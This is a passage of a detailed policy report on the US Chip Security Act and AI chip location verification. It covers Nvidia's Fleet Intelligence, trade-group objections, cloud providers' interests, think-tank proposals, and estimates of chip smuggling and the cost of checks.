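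Most of Reber's argument doesn't apply to ping-based verification, because a chip answers a ping only by signing a message, while a kill switch lets a remote command shut the chip down. New firmware always carries some risk, and a database of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies, but neither would let an attacker turn the chips off.

Reber had reason to worry about kill switches, because the bill formally before Congress still included a study of ways to modify a smuggled chip's functionality. The sponsors had dropped that study from their July 2025 draft.

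### The trade association's statement of March 2026

The Semiconductor Industry Association released its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) on March 3, about three weeks before the House committee voted. Its president, John Neuffer, said the association could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that rushing to require complex and costly features could undermine global trust in American chips.

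"On-chip" was a fair description of the bill as introduced, but the sponsors' drafts had accepted audits and company certifications since July 2025.

The association represents many more companies than the bill would affect. Its vice president told Congress that it represents nearly two-thirds of non-US chip companies as well as the US industry (Isaacs, 2025). Few of these companies design advanced AI chips. A mechanism that is infeasible for some members could be easy for Nvidia, so Neuffer's statement is weak evidence about what Nvidia can do.

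### Five objections and the replies to them

The association and six other trade groups gave the House committee a fuller version of the feasibility objection in July 2025. They argued that companies would have to track tens of millions of chips and servers, that some data centers have little or no internet connection, and that nobody had tested the technology against people trying to defeat it. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, to review the options before Congress required anything.

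The sponsors responded by amending the bill in June 2026. Commerce would now study the options first, and it could use audits instead for isolated data centers that can't answer pings. The trade groups got much of the sequence they asked for, but the final rule would still be due within a year, regardless of what the study found.

Chipmakers still have a good point about testing, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may not work against an operator who wants to cheat.

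Chipmakers also object to the cost. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware and landmark servers would cost Nvidia very little. The larger expense would probably be the staff needed to match each chip to a buyer through several layers of resellers and to investigate chips that don't respond. The June 2026 text partly addresses this objection by requiring Commerce to recommend cost-effective mechanisms, but companies won't know the cost until they see the rule.

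The sponsors responded to Nvidia's main security objection with the kill switch clause and its protection for cybersecurity. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the draft it examined excluded consumer hardware and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. These changes answer most of what Reber wrote, though no law can guarantee that the firmware will be well made.

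Loss of customer trust is probably the industry's best objection, because it applies even if the feature is harmless. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a commentary published shortly before the House committee took up the bill, accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to pursue location verification. But it argues that a government mandate would make foreign buyers think Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. Buyers can't easily check what a chip's firmware sends or to whom, so their suspicion matters as much as what the firmware does.

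Supporters reply that a mechanism need only show that a chip has not gone illegally to a country such as China. Such a narrow check should reassure some buyers, but it won't reassure a government that objects to any American monitoring on its territory.

**Lost sales.** Customers who distrust American chips may buy others. Six companies that sell tracking technology predicted the opposite in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, arguing that better verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). On this view, officials would approve a big sale to Malaysia or Indonesia more readily if they could check that the chips stayed there.

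The companies have an obvious interest in the result, and the bill promises only a Commerce report on easier terms, not faster approval.

Some of the lost sales would also be the ones the law is meant to stop. Nvidia gets paid for a chip whether or not a smuggler later buys it, and one case in March 2026 involved an alleged $2.5 billion of AI chips. Stopping that trade may not cost Nvidia much while its products are scarce, because it can sell the same chips to someone else. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that manufacturing and memory supplies were still lagging behind demand. Stopping the trade will cost Nvidia more if supply catches up.

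### From an option to a condition

When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Customers could choose whether to use the tool, which was consistent with Reber's position. Nvidia made no concession on whether the law should require such a feature, and around the time of the House committee vote in March 2026, Tom's Hardware still described the company as opposed to mandatory geo-tracking.

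On November 12, 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review of a larger concession: Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the bill's measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster recalling their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this."

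Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. Foster also wants the bill to pass. How much Nvidia conceded depends on which measures its representatives had in mind. The bill's current text would accept inspections and attestations, and agreeing that those are possible concedes very little. Still, the account is plausible because Foster is a former chip designer who was working with Nvidia on the technical questions, and the company's later actions fit the account.

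Foster did not ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia partly adopted them. Its November 30 policy requires "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

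EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes how Fleet Intelligence works. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the GPUs' health, integrity and inventory. Fleet Intelligence combines this data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate where the GPUs are. It uses the same physical principle as a ping, but it gathers more information about the customer's machines than a location check needs.

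Nvidia has moved furthest on consent. In August 2025 Reber defended software that ran "with the user's knowledge and consent". A foreign neocloud will still know about the software, but if it refuses, it presumably can't keep buying Nvidia's chips on the same terms. Nvidia has also accepted that the US government may use the results in audits, which is close to what Nvidia feared customers would dislike.

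Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check on chips and will apply Commerce's new remote access rule worldwide, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"*. At the same time, it created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board.

According to a summary line in the Thai outlet Post Today's *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026), Nvidia is preparing to develop a remote shutdown system, which would reverse the central promise of Reber's statement. IANS, EconoTimes and 박 describe the same announcement without mentioning a shutdown system, so the claim is probably a mistake.

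### What the new requirement would miss

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, far fewer than the 450,000 or more chips that smugglers may have moved into China in two years. The new requirement will increase coverage, but it applies only to neoclouds, not to distributors, universities or manufacturers with their own servers.

The software also has to be running. Suppose a reseller orders 1,000 GPUs for a neocloud in Thailand and sends 300 of them to Shenzhen before anyone installs them. Those 300 will never report a suspicious location, because nobody in Shenzhen will run the program. Nvidia would notice only if it knew that 1,000 GPUs should be in Thailand and saw only 700 reporting. To know how many should be there, it would need sales records held by server makers and resellers.

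Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that diversion happens further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military. Huang replied that "they're not my customers" and called knowing the end user a real problem. Location software doesn't help identify the end user.

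### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's clearest concession in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee was a factual one, that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) presents this as a change of view. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang denied having lied and maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

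Huang also said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier the company would not say whether the tool could do that. But Huang warned that some customers and countries might not accept the tool, so Nvidia was still raising the trust objection while advertising the product.

Another of Huang's answers strengthened the case for automated checks. Senator Mike Rounds asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said that while inspecting Megaspeed's data centers, Nvidia got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", Mollman reports. The inspections raised suspicion, but a customer could still keep inspectors from seeing everything. A signed reply from each GPU would have been useful evidence.

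Nvidia has said less about new legislation. In its November 30 announcement, it expressed confidence in Congress, working with the administration, to set "appropriate limits", including which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Nvidia thus accepted a role for Congress in deciding what it can sell, which is notable after its campaign against the GAIN AI Act. But the announcement addressed sales limits, not location verification. At the hearing, Huang promised to cooperate with government inquiries and share information about possible diversion, but neither promise amounts to support for the Chip Security Act.

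### Lobbying behind the public position

In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to House and Senate leaders of both parties to object to the GAIN AI Act, which was then in the Senate's version of the defense bill. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met Trump on December 3 and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. The final defense bill left the GAIN AI Act out.

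Nvidia and AMD tried a similar approach in 2026. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) summarizes a September 29 Politico report that both companies had stepped up contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials because they wanted the administration to get chip provisions in the defense bill removed or softened. Mills names the AI Overwatch Act and "proposed modifications to the Chip Security Act" as targets. It is unclear from the second phrase whether the companies objected to the whole Chip Security Act or only to changes that would make it stricter.

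Both companies again argued that restrictions help Chinese chipmakers, and warned of losing an important market. These are arguments against sales bans, and they have little force against a check on smuggling unless the check puts off lawful buyers elsewhere. The market has also shrunk. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026.

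Lobbying disclosures can't show how hard either company fought the Chip Security Act. Federal filings give a company's total lobbying spending for each quarter and list the subjects it lobbied on, but don't break down that spending by bill.

### AMD, Intel and the companies that sell tracking

AMD and Intel have said much less in public than Nvidia and have mostly left the argument to the trade association. AMD sells GPUs that compete directly with Nvidia's, so a mandate would cover its main AI products. Intel also makes some AI chips, but its main data center products are central processors, which the June 2026 amendment leaves out. Intel therefore has less to lose from the current text than from the 2025 bills.

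The companies behind the June 2026 letter specialize in tracking sensitive technology across borders. GeoComply, the best known, already checks users' locations for Amazon Prime Video, FanDuel, the BBC and others, so that these companies offer services only where they are allowed to. GeoComply's experience shows that businesses will pay for location checks when their licenses depend on them. That experience is less relevant to the technical problem, because finding a person's phone is different from finding a server whose owner controls the building and the network.

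Even so, the letter helps the sponsors, who can now point to companies that say the work is possible and want to do it. That makes it harder to present the whole technology industry as opposed. But the signatories are much smaller than Nvidia and don't control the chip's firmware. They would need the chipmakers' cooperation for any check that uses the chip's own key.

### Why offer a feature and oppose a duty?

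Nvidia already carries out site visits and estimates chips' locations from signal delay, and the Chip Security Act would accept both kinds of check. Nvidia could still object to the Act because its legal position would be quite different.

| | Nvidia's policy of November 2026 | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Neoclouds outside the United States | Whoever Commerce's rule names, with possible differences by region and party |
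| Method | Fleet Intelligence, plus site visits | Audits, attestations, pings or another method Commerce accepts |
| If a chip can't be located | Nvidia decides what to do, within existing law | Commerce may require a report to BIS |
| Consequence of refusing | A commercial matter between Nvidia and the customer | Penalties under export control law |
| Who can relax it | Nvidia, at any time | Commerce through its rule or a waiver, or Congress |

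The most obvious difference between voluntary and mandatory tracking is that Nvidia controls the voluntary kind. It can exempt a valued customer, delay the software if it has a bug, or drop the policy when Congress loses interest. A company that wants to keep those options can sincerely support tracking and still oppose a law requiring it.

Legal liability may matter more. Nvidia's responsibility when a reseller diverts chips depends on what Nvidia knew, so it has some reason not to collect location data, or to leave the data with the customer. Nvidia accepted more of this risk when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory, but it still chooses which customers to monitor. Under a mandate, a chip's failure to answer a ping could start a deadline for reporting it to the government.

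Chipmakers also worry about later requirements. The June 2026 text requires repeated studies of further mechanisms, and Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect. A company that accepts location verification as a legal duty will find it harder to oppose such a bill on principle.

Companies also have a tactical reason to adopt a voluntary program, because they can then tell Congress that the problem is already being handled. Nvidia announced its requirement the day before House investigators questioned Huang and three days before the Senate hearing, which suggests that it hoped to influence both. The announcement could just as easily backfire, since it shows that a mandate would be practical.

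Competition may eventually weaken Nvidia's opposition to a mandate. A foreign neocloud that dislikes Fleet Intelligence can now consider AMD's chips instead, unless AMD adopts a similar policy. A law covering both companies would remove AMD's advantage, and Nvidia would already have much of the software it needed to comply.

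## Where do the interests of cloud providers and AI developers lie?

The American hyperscalers, Nvidia's largest customers, would have to carry out much of a mandate, though Nvidia's new tracking requirement does not apply to them. They share only some of Nvidia's interests. In 2025 Microsoft publicly backed a chip export bill that Nvidia fought, and Amazon reportedly backed it in private. Neither has taken a public position on the Chip Security Act. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, supports the act.

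### Why hyperscalers differ from Nvidia

While AI chips are scarce, a GPU that Nvidia sells to a foreign company is one that Amazon or Microsoft can't buy. Restrictions on other buyers therefore do hyperscalers little harm and may shorten their wait for chips. But hyperscalers also ship servers to their own data centers abroad and rent computing power to foreign customers, so they have reason to resist rules that slow either activity.

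Some cloud providers also compete with Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Google make their own AI processors, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. The Chip Security Act would cover the more powerful of these chips once a company sent them abroad, apparently even to its own data center. As the chip's designer, the company would then have to write any firmware needed to comply. Compliance would probably be easier for it than for Nvidia, though, because chips that go straight from the factory to the company's own data center never pass through a reseller.

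### A US cloud operator in Malaysia

Suppose a US cloud company runs 20,000 GPUs in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and rents them out at $3 an hour each. Its inventory already lists each GPU's serial number and rack, and its software assigns work to each one. If 300 disappeared, the company would lose up to $21,600 a day in rent and would soon notice. A reseller that has already been paid for its GPUs doesn't have this financial reason to keep track of them.

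The operator would still have to prove this to the Commerce Department, most simply with an attestation. An operator that runs its own servers should meet the bill's test of continuous control, but it is less clear whether a company could if it leased the whole cluster to a customer who ran it.

Broken chips are a bigger problem, because the June 2026 text extends the control requirement to repair and disposal. If 5% of the GPUs failed each year, the operator would have to remove 1,000 from their racks, and they couldn't respond to pings while disconnected. The operator would need to record where each one went, whether to a repair shop or a shredder. A dishonest contractor would probably find it easier to steal chips at this stage than from a running server.

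Commerce might ask for pings instead. Cloud companies often keep GPUs off the open internet, but the operator could pass the signed replies through a gateway on its own network. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 ms to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away. A reply from the Johor site needs less than 1 ms of travel time, so the gateway could add about 25 ms of delay before the reply took as long as one from Shenzhen.

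The operator may not need a license at all, so it would gain less than supporters of a mandate might hope from a location check that speeds up licensing. The remote access rule of November 2026 exempts US-headquartered companies from its license requirement for Malaysia as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster describes the reporting duty as the exporter's, so the operator would have to file the reports when it shipped its own servers.

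Faster licensing would be worth more in places such as the Gulf, where exporters still need licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set a precedent by creating a program for "quick and reliable" exports to data centers whose operators the government had approved in advance. If a program like this accepted location data in applications, operators would have a good reason to provide it voluntarily.

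The operator might also benefit if a mandate stopped other companies in Malaysia from smuggling. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Commerce may respond to a country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Any of these could hurt an honest US company because of a local reseller's smuggling.

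The bill doesn't require a kill switch, so a missed ping would not in itself stop a GPU from working. New firmware is more likely to cause outages. Taking all 20,000 GPUs offline for an hour to install it would cost $60,000 in lost rent, which is trivial for a site this size. A faulty update that stopped them for a day would cost $1.44 million before any refunds to customers. The operator would therefore want to test the firmware first and choose when to install it.

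Liability could cost far more. A false attestation would violate export control law, under which civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. If the 300 missing GPUs were worth $30,000 each, the fine could reach $18 million. Pings would give an honest operator better evidence than its own records, but some would fail, and the operator would have to explain why.

Customer confidence seems a smaller problem for an American cloud provider than for Nvidia. A Malaysian bank that rents GPUs from an American provider already depends on a company under US jurisdiction, and the data center's location reveals nothing about the bank's data. The bank might still distrust firmware that it can't inspect, but an attestation avoids that problem because it changes nothing on the chip.

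Under these assumptions, the US operator would benefit most if Commerce used its power to set different requirements for different parties and required only an attestation from the operator.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act shows what cloud companies will support when a chip bill benefits them. Senator Jim Banks wrote it to give American buyers priority. The version the Senate put in its defense bill in September 2025 would have required chip sellers to fill US orders before selling advanced chips abroad (MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* calls this a right of first refusal and objects that it would have applied even to older chips designed to comply with earlier export limits.

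The bill's scope seems to have narrowed by December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes a priority over buyers in China and other arms-embargoed countries, rather than over all foreign buyers.

The bill also had a clause that let "trusted entities" export chips without government licenses, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). A hyperscaler that qualified could have supplied its own data centers abroad more easily. For a company in the Johor operator's position, that might have been worth more than priority access to Nvidia's chips.

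Microsoft endorsed the bill publicly, but the evidence for Amazon's support is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they supported the bill too. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Amazon did not immediately respond to its questions. The Journal also reported that Anthropic backed the bill and that Google and Meta had taken no position.

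Nvidia replied that "we never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Did Amazon and Microsoft Just Turn on Nvidia?*. If that is true, Nvidia could easily have certified that it had met American demand. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a better argument, warning that complying would "indefinitely pause legitimate global commerce". That was probably an exaggeration, but when demand exceeds supply, a seller could wait a long time before every American order was filled.

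The White House took Nvidia's side. In September 2025 its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act, and the administration worried that the act would undermine a strategy of flooding the world market with American chips (Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025)). The Senate still included the measure in the defense bill it passed 77–20 in October (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)). The House had passed its version without the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

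Microsoft's open support was not enough to overcome the combined opposition of Nvidia and the White House. It is unclear how hard Microsoft or Amazon pushed, since a company can endorse a bill without doing much to help it pass. The Chip Security Act gives them less reason to push, because it offers neither priority for scarce chips nor an exemption from licensing.

American buyers already have part of what the GAIN AI Act promised. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. The AI Overwatch Act would likewise require that certain chip sales not harm "American supply or computational capacity", according to American Compass. Even Nvidia said in its November 30 announcement that it had always supported "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries, IANS reported. Sponsors of a location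 mandate could still offer hyperscalers easier licensing, but priority over Chinese buyers is now a weaker incentive.

### Renting chips through the cloud

Cloud providers disagree more over remote access, which means renting computing power over the internet. BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing remote access was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent GPUs in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy. A location check would correctly show that those GPUs were in Malaysia, but not who was renting them.

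Congress has considered both strict and mild responses to China renting AI chips through the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act would help Commerce restrict these rentals. The House left that bill, the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act out of its 2025 defense bill (Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025)). The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Gottheimer said that China should not be able to dodge export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers could easily accept voluntary reporting, but a provider that profits from a suspicious customer has a reason not to report that customer.

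The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, opposed stronger limits. It warned in a September 2025 letter that restricting access to US cloud computing could compromise the goal of getting other countries to adopt American AI (ITI, 2025).

BIS acted before Congress. In January 2026 it required anyone applying to sell H200s to China to list any remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other places (Federal Register (2026)). The November rule went much further by covering overseas data centers that serve Chinese-headquartered companies. The exemption for US companies doesn't extend to this part of the rule, so American operators of these data centers must check whether their customers are headquartered in China.

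The rule's threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, so the Johor operator could rent 700 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company without a license, but not 800. It would still need a license if it split the 800 between two linked overseas sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing that serves such customers separate.

The operator would also have to find out who ultimately owns its customer. BIS expects data centers to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, so the same Chinese company might need a license to train a model but not to recommend products to online shoppers.

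Under the rule, a cloud company with no large Chinese customers loses little and may pick up business from rivals. A company that built overseas data centers partly for Chinese customers could lose much of those centers' income. Foreign providers in Malaysia are in the hardest position, since they need licenses both to receive chips and to rent large numbers of them to Chinese companies. American companies with spare capacity at home may have an advantage, because the rule applies to exports to overseas data centers and appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States.

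None of these measures requires a governance feature in a chip. Providers can check customers' identities and ownership through contracts, billing and company records. A chip that reported what it was computing would be more useful here than location verification, but cloud customers would have much more reason to object to it. Supporters of controls also treat remote cloud access and smuggling as separate problems. A June 2026 coalition letter published by FDD Action (2026) lists them as two ways in which China is catching up.

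### What the companies have said

The table covers public positions as of early December 2026, except for Amazon's reported private support for the GAIN AI Act.

| Company | GAIN AI Act | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Reported private support | No public position |
| Microsoft | Support | No public position |
| Google | No public position | No public position of its own; belongs to ITI, which opposes the bill |
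| Oracle | No public position | No public position |
| OpenAI | No public position | No public position of its own; belongs to ITI, which opposes the bill |
| Anthropic | Reported support | Support |
| Meta | No public position | No public position |

Anthropic has gone furthest in supporting legislation. It backs the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, and in September 2026 it left the trade association ITI over ITI's efforts to keep the three acts out of the defense bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ITI said that opposing the acts was the "broad consensus position" of its members and that the acts undermined "the American tech stack".

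ITI's opposition is weak evidence of what Google or OpenAI thinks about location verification. ITI told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that it represented 80 companies (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*), and it takes positions by consensus. In its 2025 letter, ITI said it was expressing its members' collective opinions, not the position of any one company. ITI also objected to the three bills together, so a member might object to the AI Overwatch Act's limits on sales but not to tracking chips.

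Anthropic has less to lose by giving its support than Nvidia would, because it doesn't sell chips and it competes with Chinese developers who would have less computing power if smuggling stopped. Still, giving up a trade association was a real sacrifice. Anthropic also knew how disruptive export controls could be, because the Commerce Department had forced it to shut off two of its models less than three months earlier.

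## What do think tanks and advocacy groups disagree about?

Few people in this debate now deny that smugglers are getting AI chips into China. They disagree about how many chips get through, whether a location check would catch a determined smuggler, and what the US government might ask for next. Think tanks first proposed features that could limit what a chip does, but the bills have kept mainly the idea of checking its location.

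### From an exemption to a duty

The idea took shape in two reports published in January 2024. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* at RAND, a research organization that works largely for the government. The RAND paper addressed the question BIS had asked three months earlier about features that might exempt a chip from export controls. It therefore described something a chipmaker could choose to add in return for easier sales, rather than a requirement.

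Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, who opposes the Chip Security Act, summarizes the RAND and CNAS reports. Under RAND's "offline licensing", each license would let a chip do a limited amount of processing before the user had to renew it, so a smuggler who couldn't renew would eventually have a useless chip. RAND also described limiting which other chips a chip can communicate with. This would make it harder to build a supercomputer from smuggled parts, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data. O'Grady writes that the CNAS mechanisms were similar, except that users would also report processing data to the manufacturer.

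A few months later, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the fullest early treatment of location checks. Aarne was again a co-author. The paper favored timing signals over GPS, which is more precise but easier to fake, and called for a central register of chips alongside the checks. Location checks would require much less of the chip than RAND's licenses, since a chip in the wrong country would keep working. A year later, location verification was the main requirement of the Chip Security Act. The resemblance suggests influence, though it doesn't show how the idea reached the sponsors.

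### The supporters

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the broadest case for the act. It argues that without location checks, officials must either block sales to regions with a smuggling problem, which pushes buyers there toward Chinese suppliers, or allow the sales and accept the smuggling. With checks, officials could approve more exports, though the act doesn't require them to.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. This is as much an argument for inspections as for location pings.

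Two other groups work mainly on the politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbied Republicans on the related AI Overwatch Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI has talked about the odds of passage and lawmakers gaining more control over chips, more than about how a check would work.

Support extends well beyond AI safety groups. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* calls the act "a measured approach" because companies could choose how to verify their chips. Under the current text, Commerce would make that choice, so Heritage may be endorsing a less strict law than the one now proposed. In February 2026, the American Security Fund and GeoComply, which sells location verification, urged Congress to make it a core part of export controls.

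Researchers at Georgetown's CSET think checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but they stress the shortcomings and leave the decision to policymakers. If Congress goes ahead, they would let companies try different methods for a testing period before BIS considers a specific mandate.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving, has funded AI policy work at CNAS, RAND and CSET. CSET's doubts suggest that this shared funding hasn't led all three to the same position. On the other side, trade associations such as the Information Technology Industry Council depend on member companies, some of which would have to comply with the act.

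### The critics

O'Grady objects mainly on security grounds. Chipmakers would sell the same chips to American agencies and allied governments, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location feature might learn where sensitive systems are. If the feature could also change how a chip works, the attacker might shut those systems down. Owners of old chips could be stuck with the flaw for years.

The shutdown part of this objection, like Nvidia's version of it, is much weaker against the current bill than against the May 2025 version. O'Grady's claim that chips would need extra components and more power also looks weak if chipmakers can use existing hardware. But the worry about location data remains however the bill is redrafted, because any useful system has to store that data somewhere.

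Mark Dalton makes a more specific version of the argument in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, published in November 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Many recent AI chips have a trusted execution environment, a walled-off area that protects data and holds the keys that prove the chip's identity. CSET would use this area to sign the chip's replies to location checks. Dalton objects that this gives the most protected part of the chip a new path to the network, which would defeat the purpose of walling it off.

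That goes too far, because cloud companies already use these chips' ability to prove their identity to outsiders, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out. A server can carry the messages while the protected area only signs them. Any new code in the protected area still adds some risk, and it would need independent testing before Commerce required it on every exported chip.

Dalton also criticizes the landmark servers. An attacker could flood them with traffic so that compliant chips miss their checks, which would mostly waste investigators' time. An attacker could also interfere with the timings, which is worse because it could hide a smuggled chip.

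Joseph Hoefer argued in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that location means little without context. For example, a GPU in Singapore might serve an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. O'Grady uses the same example in very similar words, so the two are better counted as one argument. The argument is right that location doesn't show who is using a chip, but it doesn't apply to a GPU in Shenzhen that no license covers.

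Free-traders object to the underlying controls. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. Dalton describes the act as a response to "the unintended consequences of prior measures". On this view, each control leads to evasion, which becomes the reason for another control. People who think the original controls are worthwhile will draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The hidden trackers also show why supporters want a mechanism in the chip itself, since a tracker in a box is useless once a smuggler repacks the goods.

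The civil liberties objection concerns both privacy and precedent. O'Grady, like Nvidia's Reber, compares the act to the Clipper chip. A ping reveals nothing about the data a chip is processing, so the privacy concern seems minor for most users. The precedent is more troubling, because the government would require companies to build a monitoring function into a product for the government's use.

### How much smuggling is there?

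The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024. That matches the median estimate in a June 2025 CNAS analysis by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whose range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newer estimate of more than 450,000 covers 2024 and 2025 together. If the two estimates are comparable, smuggling more than doubled in 2025, to about 310,000 chips. But the researchers may have used different methods, which could account for some of the apparent growth.

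These ranges are wide mostly because no one knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. If half is hidden, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much. The same known cases can therefore support totals that differ by a factor of five.

The known cases are also hard to count. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) describes a plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, or about $283,000 each. The fund's figures imply $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, and a Russian case that AI Frontiers mentions works out to about $37,500 per chip, so the 600 "chips" were probably servers containing several GPUs each.

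*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace the routes chips take instead of estimating a total. The routes include purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership structure behind an importer of $4.6 billion in chips. A location check could help with chips that physically reach China by the first two routes, but it would not show who owns an importer.

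The case for a cheap check depends less on the size of the problem than the argument over it suggests, because even 10,000 chips a year would be worth at least $360 million. The size matters more for any measure that burdens every lawful buyer.

### What would a check cost?

IAPS originally estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The 2026 figures from Avellar and Grunewald, also writing for IAPS, come to roughly $8 million to $38 million over three years. So the supporters' own estimate has grown at least eightfold, and it still leaves out the cost of staff to investigate failed checks.

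The uncertainty is partly due to the number of servers, which ranges from 39 to 500 in CSET's analysis, according to R Street Institute.

CSET's simulations are the best evidence on value for money. They strongly support pings over inspections, as far as a simulation can, but they don't show that either is worth having. Part of the benefit is deterrence, and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

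Critics mostly worry about lost sales, which these estimates don't cover. Suppose American companies sell $50 billion of covered chips abroad each year and a mandate reduces those sales by 1%. They would lose $500 million, which is 40 times Avellar and Grunewald's highest annual estimate for the servers. If checks persuaded officials to approve 1% more exports, sales would rise by the same amount. Neither side has measured the effect on sales, which could easily exceed the engineering budgets combined.

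### Can existing chips do it in software?

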